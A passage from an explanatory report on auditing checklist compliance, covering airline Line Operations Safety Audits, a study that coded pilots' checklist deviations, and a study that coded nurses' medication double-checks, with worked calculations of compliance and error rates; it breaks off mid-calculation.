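Reviewing video takes planning and labour. In the Copenhagen study, the recording system stayed off unless patients and staff consented in writing. The researchers lost one operation to a sound failure and another when a patient withdrew consent. Three people assessed the recordings, and two of them worked together on most of the operations. Still, the three phases of the checklist typically took a few minutes in total, while the longest operation kept the patient in the room for almost eight hours. A reviewer who knows where those phases fall can skip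 the rest of the recording, whereas an observer has to wait in the room between them.

### A person watching

Unlike a fixed camera, an observer can move to see past someone's shoulder, read the same gauge as the pilot, and ask a nurse afterwards why she skipped a step. This makes observation especially useful when an auditor does not yet know how a check goes wrong, and so would not know where to point a camera.

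The main weakness of using an observer is coverage. The ten Colorado hospitals contributed a median of 98 observations each, while NBAA could examine more than 140,000 flights. An observer also gets only one chance to see a quick glance or hear a mumbled answer, and people may behave differently when watched.

### Combining the sources

| Source | What it can show | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
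| Signed records | Missing sign-offs and suspicious patterns across all cases | Whether and how anyone made the check | Very low, since the records already exist |
| Staff accounts | Reasons, and what people think the check is for | Lapses that people forget, do not notice or do not admit | Low |
| Automatic data | How often a check leaves its expected trace, and changes over time | Attention, reasons and checks that leave no trace | Setting up the recording and analysis, then little per case |
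| Video | Timing, order, speech and often gaze, with the option of replay | Anything out of shot, and most silent reasoning | Equipment, consent and reviewers' time |
| A person watching | How people make the check in its setting | Occasions when nobody is watching, and most silent reasoning | Usually the highest per case |

A sensible rule is to use automatic data to find out how often people make a check at all, and observation, live or on video, to find out how they make it. If a check cannot take place without leaving a trace, the two results combine simply:

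share of due checks made properly = share that leave the trace × share of those that observers judge to be proper.

Suppose a recorder shows that crews moved the flight controls fully before 900 of 1,000 flights. Observers join a random selection of flights and see crews make the full movement on 60 of them. On 45 of those 60, the pilots also confirm that the surfaces move the right way. The estimated share of flights with both steps is 0.90 × 0.75, or 67.5%. Using only the recorder data would have given 90%. With observers alone, the audit might never have included one of the few crews that habitually skip the check.

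When a check leaves no trace, an observer has to count both how often it was due and how often it was done. Signed records can still help by showing when the check was due, provided that staff also create a record when they miss the check.

The auditor should choose the sample at random, before knowing whether anyone has complained, and log every review, even when nothing is wrong. Uber's managers could have done this with the cameras they already had, by reviewing a fixed number of randomly chosen trips each week. They could still have followed up reports of phone use, but should have counted those reviews separately, because a sample of people already under suspicion would exaggerate how common phone use was.

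## How airlines set up a Line Operations Safety Audit

Observers in a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) sit in the cockpit's spare seat and record the problems crews meet, the mistakes they make and how they respond to both. The airline agrees beforehand not to discipline any pilot for what an observer sees, and uses the results to find weaknesses across a fleet.

### From rating teamwork to recording errors

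In 1994, Delta Air Lines had a new course in crew resource management, the skills that crews use to communicate, share out work and monitor one another. LOSA grew out of managers' question about whether pilots used these skills on ordinary flights. The airline had results from simulator sessions and from line checks, in which an examiner assesses a crew on a normal flight, but many managers thought these showed what pilots could do rather than what they usually did.

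Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003) describe in *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)* how Delta and the University of Texas devised the audit. Within three months, observers from the airline and the university had watched more than 450 flights. They wrote an account of each phase of flight and rated skills such as leadership and cross-checking. Pilots received a letter assuring them that these were not check flights and that the data would go straight to the university.

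An airline can't tell from a poor cross-checking rating which item the crew failed to check or what happened next, so the Texas researchers began to record individual problems and mistakes as well. Klinect and colleagues date the first such audit, at Continental Airlines, to 1996, while the FAA dates the change to 1997. Continental later repeated the audit to see whether its improvements had worked. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, endorsed the method in 1999. ICAO's *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* (2002) is a manual for airlines that want to run an audit, and includes a completed sample form.

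### What an observer records on one flight

The method uses three definitions. A *threat* is a situation from outside the cockpit that the crew have to manage, such as a thunderstorm or a late change of runway. Other people's mistakes also count, so the observer records a threat if the crew discover that ground staff have loaded the wrong amount of fuel. An *error* is something the crew do, or fail to do, that leads to a deviation from what they or their airline intended or expected. An *undesired aircraft state* is a situation in which the crew have put the aircraft at unnecessary risk, such as by flying at the wrong altitude.

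ICAO defines "error" more broadly here than people do in everyday speech. A captain who deliberately leaves out a required callout has made an error, even if no harm follows. ICAO divides errors into five types: intentional non-compliance, procedural errors (the crew meant to follow the procedure but slipped or forgot), communication errors, lack of skill or knowledge, and decisions that add unnecessary risk where no procedure applies.

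Many of the codes on ICAO's form concern checklists. An observer can record that the crew missed an item, that they ran the list from memory or at the wrong time, or that one pilot ran it alone without challenge and response. Another code covers a pilot who answers "checked" for an item that nobody has checked, as happened before the Madrid accident.

In an invented example, the first officer is flying and the captain is working the radio. Soon after takeoff, the captain selects the wrong frequency. The first officer notices, and the captain corrects it. During the descent, a controller assigns them a different runway, and both pilots become busy with the new approach. Each should now reset an altimeter from the standard cruising setting to the local air pressure, which is lower. The captain does, but the first officer forgets.

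The captain then reads "altimeters" from the approach checklist, and the first officer answers "set" without looking. The autopilot is using the first officer's altimeter, so the aircraft levels off nearly 300 feet too low. The captain sees that the two altimeters disagree and says so. The first officer corrects the setting and climbs back to the right altitude.

The observer records the runway change as a threat that the crew mismanaged, because it contributed to an error. The errors go on a separate sheet:

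| Error | Type | Who made it | Who noticed it | Crew's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong radio frequency | Procedural | Captain | First officer | Trapped it | Inconsequential |
| Altimeter still on the cruise setting | Procedural | First officer | Nobody | None | Another error |
| "Set" as the answer for a wrong altimeter setting | Procedural | First officer | Nobody | None | Undesired aircraft state |

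*Trapping* an error means noticing and correcting it before it has consequences. The captain discovered the altimeter problem only after the aircraft was at the wrong altitude, so the observer records both the discovery and the crew's recovery under the undesired aircraft state.

The observer also writes an account of each phase of flight, including what the crew did well, and rates their teamwork from 1 (poor) to 4 (outstanding). ICAO advises making only brief notes in a pocket notebook while in the cockpit. The full write-up often takes three or four hours, according to Klinect and colleagues. Observers who struggle with the codes can focus on describing what happened and leave the coding to an analyst.

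ICAO's sample form has no place to count the checklist items that crews complete properly. Airlines can therefore use it to calculate checklist errors per flight, but not the share of required checks that crews miss.

### The ten operating characteristics

Klinect and colleagues list ten characteristics and say that an audit without all of them is not a LOSA. Each one guards against a particular way in which the results could mislead:

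1. Observers watch only regularly scheduled flights. Crews on training flights and line checks expect an assessment, so their behaviour is a poor guide to an ordinary day.
2. The data are anonymous and confidential. Observers leave out names, dates and flight numbers, and the airline sees results only for a fleet or for the whole company. Pilots who feared for their jobs might "fake good performance".
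3. Crews can refuse. The observer then finds another flight and asks no questions, which helps to convince pilots that this is not a test. Refusals are normally rare. If there are many, the airline should suspend the audit, because the pilots do not trust it. The crews who still agreed might also be unusually careful ones.
4. Management and the pilots' union sponsor the audit together. They sign an agreement that nobody will use the data for discipline, so pilots don't have to rely on management's word alone. The LOSA Collaborative, a private organisation that the method's developers set up to run audits, refuses to work without one.
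5. The form covers the conditions that affect a crew as well as the crew's actions. Without the late runway change, the first officer's altimeter error would look like simple carelessness.
6. The observers are people whom pilots trust, and they train together. Most should be ordinary pilots from the same airline, chosen from names that appear on both a management list and a union list. Crews are less likely to put on a performance for a colleague than for an examiner, and joint training makes observers more likely to code the same event in the same way. A limit of 15 flights each protects against fatigue.
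7. The data go to a trusted place, either an outside organisation or one person whom management and the union appoint jointly. This prevents an account of a single flight from reaching a manager who might recognise the crew.
8. A meeting verifies the data. Three to five representatives of the airline go through the recorded threats and errors with an analyst. If an observer has marked a crew down for omitting a callout that no written procedure requires, they correct the record. Otherwise, the observers' personal ideas of good flying would inflate the error count.
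9. The airline draws its targets for improvement from patterns in the data. A single alarming flight, or a manager's favourite theory, might otherwise set the priorities.
10. Pilots hear the results and what management plans to do about them. Those who hear nothing may conclude that the audit was pointless and be warier of the next observer.

The drawback of promising not to punish pilots is that an airline may learn that some crews ignore checklists but be unable to find and retrain them. The argument for the promise is that the airline would not get this information without it, because pilots who expect consequences will fly as they do on a line check. Names also add little to a measurement of a whole fleet. If many crews make the same mistake, the likely cause is something they share, such as a confusing display or an ambiguous procedure, and the airline can fix that without identifying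 the crews.

By 2003, after more than 2,200 observed flights, the LOSA Collaborative knew of no airline that had disciplined a pilot because of a LOSA observation. Some airlines are still uneasy about promising immunity. For them, ICAO's minimum is to keep the data confidential and free of anything that could identify a crew or a flight.

The promise still allows observers to speak up in a dangerous situation, and they discuss during training when they should do so. An airline can also use line checks to find pilots who need help. De-identification is harder in a very small company. If a charter operator has only four pilots, colleagues can guess who was flying even when the names are left out.

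### The order of work at Regional Express

Regional Express, an Australian airline formed by the merger of two regional carriers, used an audit to look for differences in cockpit habits that had survived the merger but might not appear in formal flight checks. Its safety manager, Eames-Brown (2007), described the process in *Regional Airline Line Operations Safety Audit*.

Management and the pilots' association first agreed to keep the data confidential and to use the results to improve safety. A steering committee decided what to study and planned the flights. In February 2005, the airline sent its crews a memo that explained the audit, asked for volunteer observers and told pilots they could refuse to take part. The airline did not want its training and checking staff to act as observers.

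The observers trained for five days. Each then made at least two trial observations and came back to compare notes and receive individual feedback before starting the audit. ICAO's manual, which draws on US Airways' experience, allows only about two days for training but also recommends coaching observers once the flights have begun.

In April and May 2005, six observers watched 57 flights by 30 crews at 26 airports. One captain and three first officers from Regional Express made 51 of the observations, and two observers from the LOSA Collaborative made the other six. The first officers averaged 13 flights each, close to the recommended limit of 15. Observers also interviewed 23 of the crews during quiet periods of flight, asking, for example, how normal operations differed from training.

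These numbers are modest but within ICAO's guidance, which suggests about 50 randomly selected crews for a large fleet and about 30 for a smaller one. ICAO advises treating observations of fewer than 25 crews as case studies. An airline should count crews separately from flights, because a crew observed twice may repeat the same habits.

The observers sent encrypted reports to the LOSA Collaborative, whose analysts compared the codes with the written accounts. Pilots who knew the aircraft well then joined the analysts to check each event against the airline's manuals, and signed off on the data. The airline kept the errors the reviewers removed in a separate database for later review.

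The final data contained 281 threats, an average of 4.9 per flight. Bad weather and air traffic control were the most common threats that the airline could not control, each affecting 54% of flights. Eames-Brown did not publish the number of errors, which went to the airline in a confidential report. Confidentiality may have encouraged the crews to behave normally, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how well the crews followed their checklists.

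The airline next turns the results into targets. ICAO advises report writers to describe problems and leave solutions to the departments concerned. Darby (2012) reported in *Drawing the Line* that a safety specialist at IranAir, which ran its first LOSA in 2009, attributed a large number of errors to poor training. Regional Express reviewed its training and checking, and introduced databases to compare pilots' training results with internal benchmarks. An airline then tells its pilots what it found and what it will change, and can repeat the audit after two or three years.

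Departments that take no part in planning an audit may resist its findings. ICAO describes a large airline whose safety department sent observers into cockpits and collected sound data. The training and flight operations departments felt threatened and were not very receptive. A few years later, the airline ran a successful LOSA owned jointly by all three departments and the union.

### Current guidance and use

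US airlines can still use the FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006), an advisory circular that the FAA lists as active. LOSA is voluntary for them. An airline does not need the FAA's approval to run an audit and does not have to share the results. The LOSA Collaborative's *Benchmark with the LOSA Archive* lists Alaska, American, Delta and FedEx among the operators that have run an accredited programme or have one now.

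The US Air Force, the US Navy and several helicopter operators have also used LOSA, according to the trade publication AIN (2018). AIN criticized some firms offering LOSA to business-jet operators for not following FAA or ICAO guidance. The FAA promotes a version for maintenance and ramp work, in which colleagues observe one another, and calls it a Line Operations Safety Assessment rather than an Audit to encourage people to volunteer.

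### Criticisms and replies

*State of the art LOSA* (Joseph and Moulin, 2005), a review written for France's civil aviation authority as part of the LOSANGE project, estimated the cost at about €350,000 per audit. An airline needs a second audit to see whether its changes have worked, which brings the total to about €700,000. Much of the work comes after the flights, and checking and preparing the data can take up to 70% of the processing effort.

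Eames-Brown agreed that LOSA was largely beyond the reach of regional airlines, although they arguably needed it most. Regional Express had a government grant. For maintenance and ramp work, the FAA suggests that small organisations train members of the working crew as observers and make as few as two or three observations a week. An airline could also spread out its cockpit observations, but it would still have to pay for an extra person on each observed flight because neither pilot can act as the observer.

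Joseph and Moulin's most serious objection is that observers do not discuss what they saw with the crew afterwards. If a pilot uses the wrong phrase on the radio, an observer may be unable to tell whether this was a slip, a gap in knowledge or a deliberate shortcut. In ICAO's own sample form, for example, the crew repeatedly failed to cross-check altitude changes, and the observer coded this as intentional because it happened several times. But a crew can also forget a check repeatedly, or never have learned to do it.

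LOSA's designers replied that a debriefing would make crews feel they were being assessed, and that pilots' explanations could make the data less objective. This is a good answer if the airline only wants to know how often crews omit a check, since it can count intentional and accidental omissions together. It is less convincing if the airline wants to choose a remedy, because reminders may help pilots who forget the check but not those who think it is useless. As a compromise, the airline could finish the observations and then ask a separate group of pilots why crews might omit the check.

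Joseph and Moulin also think that LOSA's designers are too quick to treat departures from procedure as failures. An experienced pilot may depart from a procedure because it does not fit the situation, or ignore a harmless slip to concentrate on something more important. ICAO says that errors are a normal part of human work, and that LOSA also identifies good performance that other crews can learn from. Observers can record good performance on the form, but Joseph and Moulin found no examples of good practice in the published results they studied.

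They also warn that the errors observers see most often may not be the ones crews make most often. A missed checklist item is much easier to see than a misjudgement. In one set of results, only 2% of recorded errors occurred during taxi-in and parking, but the observers may have been paying less attention by then. Eames-Brown calls the observed error rate a conservative estimate, because observers miss some errors and others happen only in a pilot's head.

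Crews may still behave well because somebody is watching. Klinect and colleagues call this "a real concern", and many of the ten characteristics exist to reduce it. The FAA argues that staff may change their behaviour when a programme starts, but soon return to normal if the observers are their peers. That argument is more persuasive for maintenance and ramp work, where the same people may see observers every week. At Regional Express, observers joined each crew for about two flights on average, which gave crews little time to get used to them.

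Dismukes and Berman's observers saw many departures from procedure on sixty airline flights, so crews clearly make mistakes even when they are watched. If pilots are more careful in front of an observer, though, a LOSA will underestimate their usual error rate. An airline can therefore take a high rate of missed checks seriously, because crews probably miss at least as many when they are alone. A low rate is harder to interpret, because crews may have made their checks only because they were being observed.

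## Coding checklist use on airline flights

LOSA observers have to record everything from thunderstorms to radio calls, which leaves them limited attention for checklists. Two NASA-funded studies examined checklist use more closely. The earlier one described how pilots cut checklists short, and the later one, by Dismukes and Berman, counted these shortcuts on 60 flights.

### An early list of shortcuts

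In *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, Degani and Wiener (1990) describe what they saw on 72 flights by 42 crews at one American airline. They didn't tell the crews what they were studying and took no notes during the flights. They also interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines.

A checklist normally protects against mistakes in two ways, as Degani and Wiener explain in *Cockpit Checklists*, a later article on the same research. One is the second look that a verification list gives to controls the crew have already set. The other is that two pilots take part, so one can notice what the other has missed. Most of the shortcuts removed at least one of these protections:

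- Some pilots ran the checklist from memory. They touched the card but left it in its slot, or took it out at night without turning on a light to read it by.
- The pilot reading the list kept looking at the card and did not check the other pilot's answers.
- The pilot answering gave the standard reply as soon as the item was read, especially during a busy approach.
- One pilot read out several items together, and the other answered them all at once.
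- When a list was long, pilots set the controls as they read it, so it no longer checked earlier work.
- Pilots mumbled the call that the checklist was complete, or left it out.

To compensate, some pilots answered every item first and then looked over the controls to see whether their answers were true. Others ran their own check from memory just before takeoff. Degani and Wiener thought these habits were fragile because they depend on spare time and an interruption can easily prevent them. The habits also complicate an audit, since an observer who stops watching after the last answer will miss any later look at the controls.

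Degani and Wiener listed what an observer should look for. They did not intend to produce statistics, and their list does not give the expected frequency of each item.

### One observer on sixty flights

Berman, an airline pilot with considerable LOSA experience, made all the observations in Dismukes and Berman's study. Between 2005 and 2008 he observed 60 flights, 58 at two large airlines (one American and one foreign) and two at another American airline. Thirty-nine were part of a LOSA. For the other 21, management and the union sent crews a joint letter explaining the study. No crew refused to be observed.

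Before each flight, Berman studied the airline's manual for that aircraft and reviewed a printed observation guide. He did not take the guide out in the cockpit because shuffling paper might have distracted the pilots. He made notes on a small pad and wrote a full account in a standard format immediately after the flight. The researchers later used these accounts to code each event, what led to it, whether anyone corrected it and what followed. They grouped similar events into categories afterwards rather than starting with a fixed list.

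They called these events "deviations" because some were not mistakes. For example, pilots at all three airlines had to call out when the aircraft was 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude. If a controller radios at that moment, it can be sensible to listen first and make the call late. Berman still recorded the late call because he was trying to capture every departure from the written procedure.

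The researchers also did not try to separate deliberate deviations from accidental ones, because they could rarely tell them apart. A captain who fails to call for a checklist may have forgotten it, or may be in the habit of letting the first officer start it. LOSA observers do make this judgement. In a 1999 analysis of LOSA data that Dismukes and Berman cite, Klinect, Wilhelm and Helmreich classed 54% of errors as intentional.

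### What Berman recorded

Berman recorded 899 deviations: 194 in using checklists, 391 in monitoring the aircraft and the other pilot's actions, and 314 in other procedures, such as setting up systems or programming the flight computer. Each flight had at least one deviation, and the average was 15.

The most common checklist deviation involved *flow-then-check*, the kind of verification list these airlines mostly used. A pilot first sets and checks the controls from memory, working around the panels in a fixed order (the flow). The crew then read a checklist to verify the most important items. A *read-do* procedure, the "do list" described earlier, has no flow and is used by airlines mostly for emergencies.

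At one airline, the flow before arrival included turning on the seat belt sign, checking the pressurisation and scanning the flight instruments for failure warnings. The checklist repeated only the first two. A pilot who skipped the flow would do those two items once instead of twice, and would not scan the instruments.

| Checklist deviation | Times recorded | Times someone corrected it |
|---|---|---|
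| Flow-then-check procedure done as read-do | 48 | 1 |
| Answer without an effective look | 43 | 7 |
| Item omitted, incomplete or incorrect | 42 | 6 |
| Checklist started at a bad time | 31 | 4 |
| Checklist done from memory | 17 | 0 |
| Checklist not started when due | 13 | 10 |
| Total | 194 | 28 |

The 43 answers without an effective look include several behaviours. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes a captain who answered "Closed" to the item "Doors?" while looking down at his flight bag. A cargo door was open, and the first officer caught the mistake. Another captain answered "On" when asked about the air supply from the auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine. He was looking at the switch as he spoke, but the supply was off.

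Pilots also sometimes completed only part of an item. One checklist required them to answer "Set and checked" for the hydraulics, which meant looking at both the pump switches overhead and the pressure gauges in front of them, but some looked only at the switches. Berman and Dismukes suspect that many of these pilots did not know they had left anything out.

Poor timing also caused problems. One captain called for the taxi checklist as the aircraft approached a runway intersection, so the first officer looked down at the card when both pilots needed to look outside. Calling for it then could have made the flight less safe even if the crew completed every item correctly.

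Redundant checks sometimes failed together. On a few of one airline's Boeing 737s, the first officer had to change a pressurisation setting after engine start. On one flight the first officer forgot, and the pilots then went through two checklists that covered the setting without noticing it was wrong, much as the Helios crew had.

### Differences between flights

Berman saw two or fewer checklist deviations on each of 31 flights, and between 3 and 13 on each of the other 29. Crews who made more checklist deviations before takeoff also tended to make more afterwards, with a correlation of 0.54. Dismukes and Berman took this as a sign that some crews follow procedures more strictly than others.

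However, the observer could have produced part of that correlation. Berman recorded more checklist deviations in the aircraft he knew best. If he noticed more deviations throughout flights on familiar aircraft, the counts before and after takeoff would rise together even if those crews were no less careful. The researchers therefore did not compare airlines or aircraft types. They also could not measure how reliable the coding was, because only one observer could go on each flight. Berman was sometimes writing when the crew was busiest, so he probably missed some deviations then.

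LOSA data also suggest that crews differ. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, flights in the LOSA archive with no intentional departures from procedure averaged 2.1 unintentional errors. Flights with one intentional departure averaged 3.9, and those with two or more averaged 7.5, although all three groups faced about the same number of threats. Here too, a more observant observer could record more departures and more errors.

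Crews on their first day together averaged 18.6 deviations per flight, compared with 13.9 for other crews. *Crew Familiarity* (Thomas and Petrilli, 2006) also found more errors among unfamiliar crews on 154 flights at one airline, but no significant difference in how well crews dealt with those errors. Crews running behind schedule did not make significantly more deviations, although only 15 of Berman's flights were late.

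### Who caught the deviations

Somebody trapped 161 of the 899 deviations, or 18%. The pilots themselves trapped 129, or 14%. The total also included 17 that air traffic controllers caught and 11 that Berman caught. In one case, a first officer reversed the digits of a heading just before takeoff while the captain was busy steering onto the runway. Berman spoke up because the wrong heading could have brought the plane into conflict with other aircraft.

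The correction rate depended on the type of deviation. Someone corrected 14 of the 18 deviations in using the autopilot's control panel, but only 1 of the 113 omitted verifications. Dismukes and Berman suggest that pilots are more likely to catch deviations with conspicuous consequences. A wrong altitude stays on the display for the other pilot to see, but a missing cross-check leaves no visible sign, so crews can lose a safeguard without realising it. When a pilot failed to start a checklist, however, the other pilot suggested running it in 10 of the 13 cases.

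Rank also made a difference. Monitoring captains trapped 27.9% of the deviations by first officers who were flying, while monitoring first officers trapped only 12.1% of the deviations by captains. Berman could not tell whether first officers noticed less or were less willing to speak up. In earlier simulator research that Dismukes and Berman cite, pilots of both ranks most often said they had noticed an error but thought it too minor to mention. Not noticing was the second most common reason, so an auditor would often be wrong to treat silence as inattention.

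LOSA's "fail to respond" code also does not show whether a crew missed an error or ignored it. *Models of Threat, Error, and CRM in Flight Operations* (Helmreich, Klinect and Wilhelm, 1999) uses the code for both.

### Why other studies found higher trapping rates

Dismukes and Berman compared their 18% with two higher figures. Klinect and his co-authors had reported in 1999 that crews trapped 36% of errors in LOSA observations, and Thomas and Petrilli had reported that crews detected and managed 63%.

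The most convincing explanation for Berman's lower trapping rate is that he counted many more small deviations that a pilot might reasonably let pass. The 1999 LOSA study found 1.84 errors per flight, so a 36% trapping rate means about 0.7 trapped errors per flight. Berman recorded 15 deviations per flight, and 18% of those is about 2.7, so people on his flights made about four times as many corrections.

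Thomas and Petrilli collected their data on normal airline flights, but Dismukes and Berman described the work as a simulator study. Dismukes and Berman also suggested that simulators do not fully reproduce the pressures of real flights, but that cannot explain the 63% because the data did not come from a simulator.

Counting trivial events does not explain every difference between studies. *The NOTECHS+*, a paper on a scale for rating crew skills, summarises an earlier study by Thomas at a South-East Asian airline. Observers recorded 508 errors in 323 observations, about 1.6 per observation, which is close to the 1999 LOSA figure. Yet crews managed less than a quarter of the errors efficiently. "Managed efficiently" may be a stricter standard than "trapped". The airlines may also have differed, as Helmreich and colleagues found between 0.86 and 2.5 errors per flight at three airlines.

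An airline would learn more about whether its crews are improving by repeating its own audit with the same definitions and instructions than by comparing its results with published rates.

### What each denominator supports

Dismukes and Berman emphasise that crews did nearly everything correctly. Taking the airline with 197 checklist challenges and responses as an example, they estimated that deviations occurred on well under 1% of opportunities. Nobody counted all the opportunities, so this is a rough estimate, and other reasonable denominators give very different results:

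| What is counted | Approximate rate |
|---|---|
| Deviations per opportunity to deviate | Under 1% |
| Checklist deviations per item read out | 4 per 100 |
| Deviations affecting a whole checklist, per checklist due | 18 per 100 |
| Flights with at least one checklist deviation | 68% |
| "1,000 feet to go" calls that pilots missed or made late | One third |
| Approaches that crews continued when they should have abandoned them | 8 of 9 |

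The second and third rows assume that every flight used the example airline's checklists, which have 10 lists with 80 items to read out. The third row counts the 109 deviations in which crews ran a checklist as read-do or from memory, started it at a bad time or did not start it when it was due. These figures are approximate, but they show how much the choice of unit matters. For example, running a list from memory counts as one deviation but can affect every item on the list.

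The figure of under 1% supports the view that these were skilled pilots who usually followed their procedures. It is weak evidence that any particular check is reliable, because the overall figure can stay low even if pilots often miss a few checks among hundreds of easy ones.

Pilots have only a few seconds to make the altitude call, and an automatic chime sounds at the same point. In many of the recorded deviations, the pilot made the call only after hearing the chime. A late call still draws attention to the altitude, but it no longer provides a warning independent of the aircraft's system, which may not chime if someone has set it incorrectly.

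The stakes were higher in the last row of the table. Airlines require pilots to abandon a landing if the aircraft is not at the right speed, on the right path and properly configured by a set height, usually 1,000 or 500 feet. Eleven of the 60 approaches failed to meet these criteria at some point. Two crews corrected the problem in time, one abandoned the approach and eight continued. All eight stabilised the aircraft before landing, but one did so only at 200 feet and landed too far along the runway. Nine cases are too few for a precise rate, but they show that the airlines could not assume crews would follow the rule.

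The recorded share of flights with a checklist deviation depends on how closely the observer looks. Berman found deviations on 68% of flights, while the Flight Safety Foundation reports checklist errors on 26% of flights in the LOSA archive. Berman was looking specifically for small departures from checklist procedure, whereas LOSA observers have many other things to record.

Dismukes and Berman also examined what happened after the deviations on 31 of the flights. Of 518 deviations, 460 (89%) had no visible outcome beyond weakening a safeguard. Another 44 (8.5%), or about 1.4 per flight, led to an undesired aircraft state, such as the wrong speed or a misconfigured system.

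The 89% is good evidence that airlines have many overlapping safeguards, but weaker evidence that the missed checks were unnecessary. If a switch is already in the right position, failing to check it has no effect, even if the same check would be important on another day. Only five of the 44 deviations that led to an undesired state involved checklists. Most were mistakes in flying the aircraft or operating its systems, which a check might have caught. Crews sometimes missed the same wrong setting during both the flow and the checklist.

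The share of errors with consequences can also mislead when an airline compares itself with others. At one airline that Helmreich and colleagues studied, crews made 0.86 errors per flight, and 18% had consequences. At another, crews made 2.5 errors per flight, and 7% had consequences. Both airlines therefore had between 0.15 and 0.18 consequential errors per flight, despite the large differences in percentage and error count.

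### Why a pilot might answer without looking

Dismukes and Berman call their psychological explanations for the deviations "somewhat speculative, but arguably plausible". They drew on existing research because they had no opportunity to discuss the deviations with the crews.

A pilot may answer a checklist item from memory because they set the control only moments earlier, during the flow. Manuals are often vague about whether pilots have to look again. Some items depend on memory, such as whether the ground crew have signalled that their equipment is clear. But the pilot has set the same control on hundreds of other flights, perhaps including one a few hours ago, and may confuse one of those occasions with this one.

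Expectation can also affect what a pilot sees. A switch is nearly always in the right position, so a pilot who glances at it may perceive the usual position even when the switch is set wrong. Dismukes and Berman call this "looking without seeing", and it may explain why the captain who looked at the air supply switch answered "On". Many of the pilots Degani and Wiener interviewed said they had looked at a wrongly set item, perceived it as correct and answered accordingly. These accounts are evidence that the problem exists, but they can't show how often it happens.

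Knowing what value to expect usually helps pilots. According to *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, it lets them take in information more efficiently and recognise when something does not fit. The problem is therefore hard to solve by telling pilots to stop expecting the right answer.

With enough repetition, a pilot may respond to "flaps" automatically, before deciding to look. Degani and Wiener note that on Delta Flight 1141, less than a second passed between the flaps challenge and the answer. Habits like this can develop unnoticed because a careless answer has no consequences when the control is set correctly.

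Interruptions cause a different problem because the pilot has to remember to return to a task later, which psychologists call *prospective memory*. In a normal sequence, finishing one step reminds the pilot of the next, but a radio call or a delayed fuel truck can break that link. A paper checklist does not mark the unfinished item, so the pilot has to remember it, which the Spanair crew failed to do. Several airlines told pilots to call "hold" when they stopped partway through a list, but most of the pilots Degani and Wiener interviewed said they very rarely did.

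Interruptions cannot explain all the missed items. In many of the cases Berman recorded, he saw nothing outside the checklist that could have disrupted it.

An observer can sometimes narrow down the explanation for a wrong answer. The captain who looked at his flight bag could not have been misreading the door display. The captain who faced the air supply switch may have misread it, or he may have answered automatically, and his head would have pointed the same way in either case. Eye tracking could help a little more. Dismukes and Berman say that a pilot needs to look at an item for at least 300 milliseconds to take in the information properly. A shorter glance would suggest that the check was inadequate, but a longer one would not prove that the pilot had noticed the setting.

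## Coding medication double-checks on hospital wards

Part of a medication check is easier to observe than whether a pilot has read a gauge, because nurses who check a medicine together usually talk about it. An observer can hear whether the second nurse already knew the expected answer. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li, Raban and colleagues (2021) used this distinction to classify the checks on 5,140 doses given to 1,523 children at a hospital in Sydney.

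The hospital's policy was unusually explicit. For most medicines, a second nurse had to verify the order, the dose for the child's weight, the calculation, the prepared medicine and the patient's identity, among other things. The two nurses were not supposed to tell each other anything about the medicine before or during the check, and a flow chart set out what each should do. Double-checking was optional for lower-risk medicines such as creams and vitamins.

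Seven observers with nursing or pharmacy qualifications trained for eight weeks, partly on the wards. Between April and September 2016 they visited nine wards between 7 am and 10 pm, including weekends. On each visit they followed a nurse chosen at random from those who were available and had agreed to take part. In total, 298 nurses agreed, more than 95% of those on the wards. The observers used a handheld device to record each medicine, its dose and route, and how the nurses checked it.

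The observers did not see the patients' charts. A reviewer later compared the observers' records with the charts to look for errors, without knowing how the nurses had checked each dose. A reviewer who knew might have searched harder for errors in doses that nobody had double-checked, which would have made double-checking look more effective than it was.

### The four codes

The observers gave every dose one of four codes. The examples here are invented.

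| Code | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | The second nurse completes every step the observer can see without hearing the first nurse's result | The second nurse reads the chart, works out that the child needs 150 mg of paracetamol, and only then looks at the syringe |
| Primed | The first nurse shares information about at least one step | The first nurse says "It's 150 mg of paracetamol", and the second nurse compares the syringe with the chart |
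| Incomplete | The nurses leave out at least one step | The second nurse compares the bottle with the chart, but walks away before the first nurse draws up the dose |
| None | No second nurse takes part | One nurse prepares the medicine and gives it alone |

The code for an independent check is strict. If the first nurse mentions the drug's name, the whole check counts as primed, even if the second nurse then calculates the dose from scratch. But the code is more lenient than the hospital's policy in one respect, because the researchers did not require both nurses to verify the patient's identity separately.

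A check can be both primed and incomplete, so anyone who reuses these codes should decide beforehand which one takes priority.

### How the same doses give 93.5% or 1.0%

The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses made an independent check of 36 (1.0%) and a primed check of 3,296 (92.5%). The other 231 (6.5%) had an incomplete check or none.

If compliance means that two nurses completed the check together, the rate is

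(36 + 3,296) ÷ 3,563 = 93.5%.

If it means that they followed the written policy, which required independence, the rate is

36 ÷ 3,563 = 1.0%.

Westbrook and colleagues describe compliance as very high but rarely independent, which is fair as long as readers see both parts of that description. A hospital that reported only the 93.5% compliance rate would give the impression that its policy was working as written. The coding of incomplete checks also matters, but much less. The whole study had 104 of them, so counting them as compliant could raise the rate from 93.5% to 96.4% at most.

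The 1.0% can understate how often nurses thought for themselves, because one primed step disqualifies the whole check. If a check has three unrelated steps and nurses do each one independently 22% of the time, they will do all three independently only about 1% of the time (0.22 × 0.22 × 0.22). In practice the steps are probably related, since a nurse who announces the drug is likely to announce the dose as well. But a hospital would want to know whether its nurses prime every step or just the first, and a single code for the whole check does not show this. The researchers could not investigate whether the amount of priming made a difference.

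### Whether checked doses contained fewer errors

The researchers counted departures from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or the hospital's medication policies as errors, but left out doses given at the wrong time. Where a double-check was required, the reviewer found 72 errors per 100 doses that were double-checked and 71 per 100 doses that were not. Where it was optional, nurses double-checked 416 of 1,577 doses. The reviewer found 29 errors per 100 of these doses, compared with 37 per 100 doses that one nurse checked alone.

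The researchers compared the groups using odds ratios. The odds of an error are the number of doses with an error divided by the number without one. If no dose had more than one error, the odds for the optional group would be 29 ÷ 71, or 0.41, with a double-check and 37 ÷ 63, or 0.59, without one. Then

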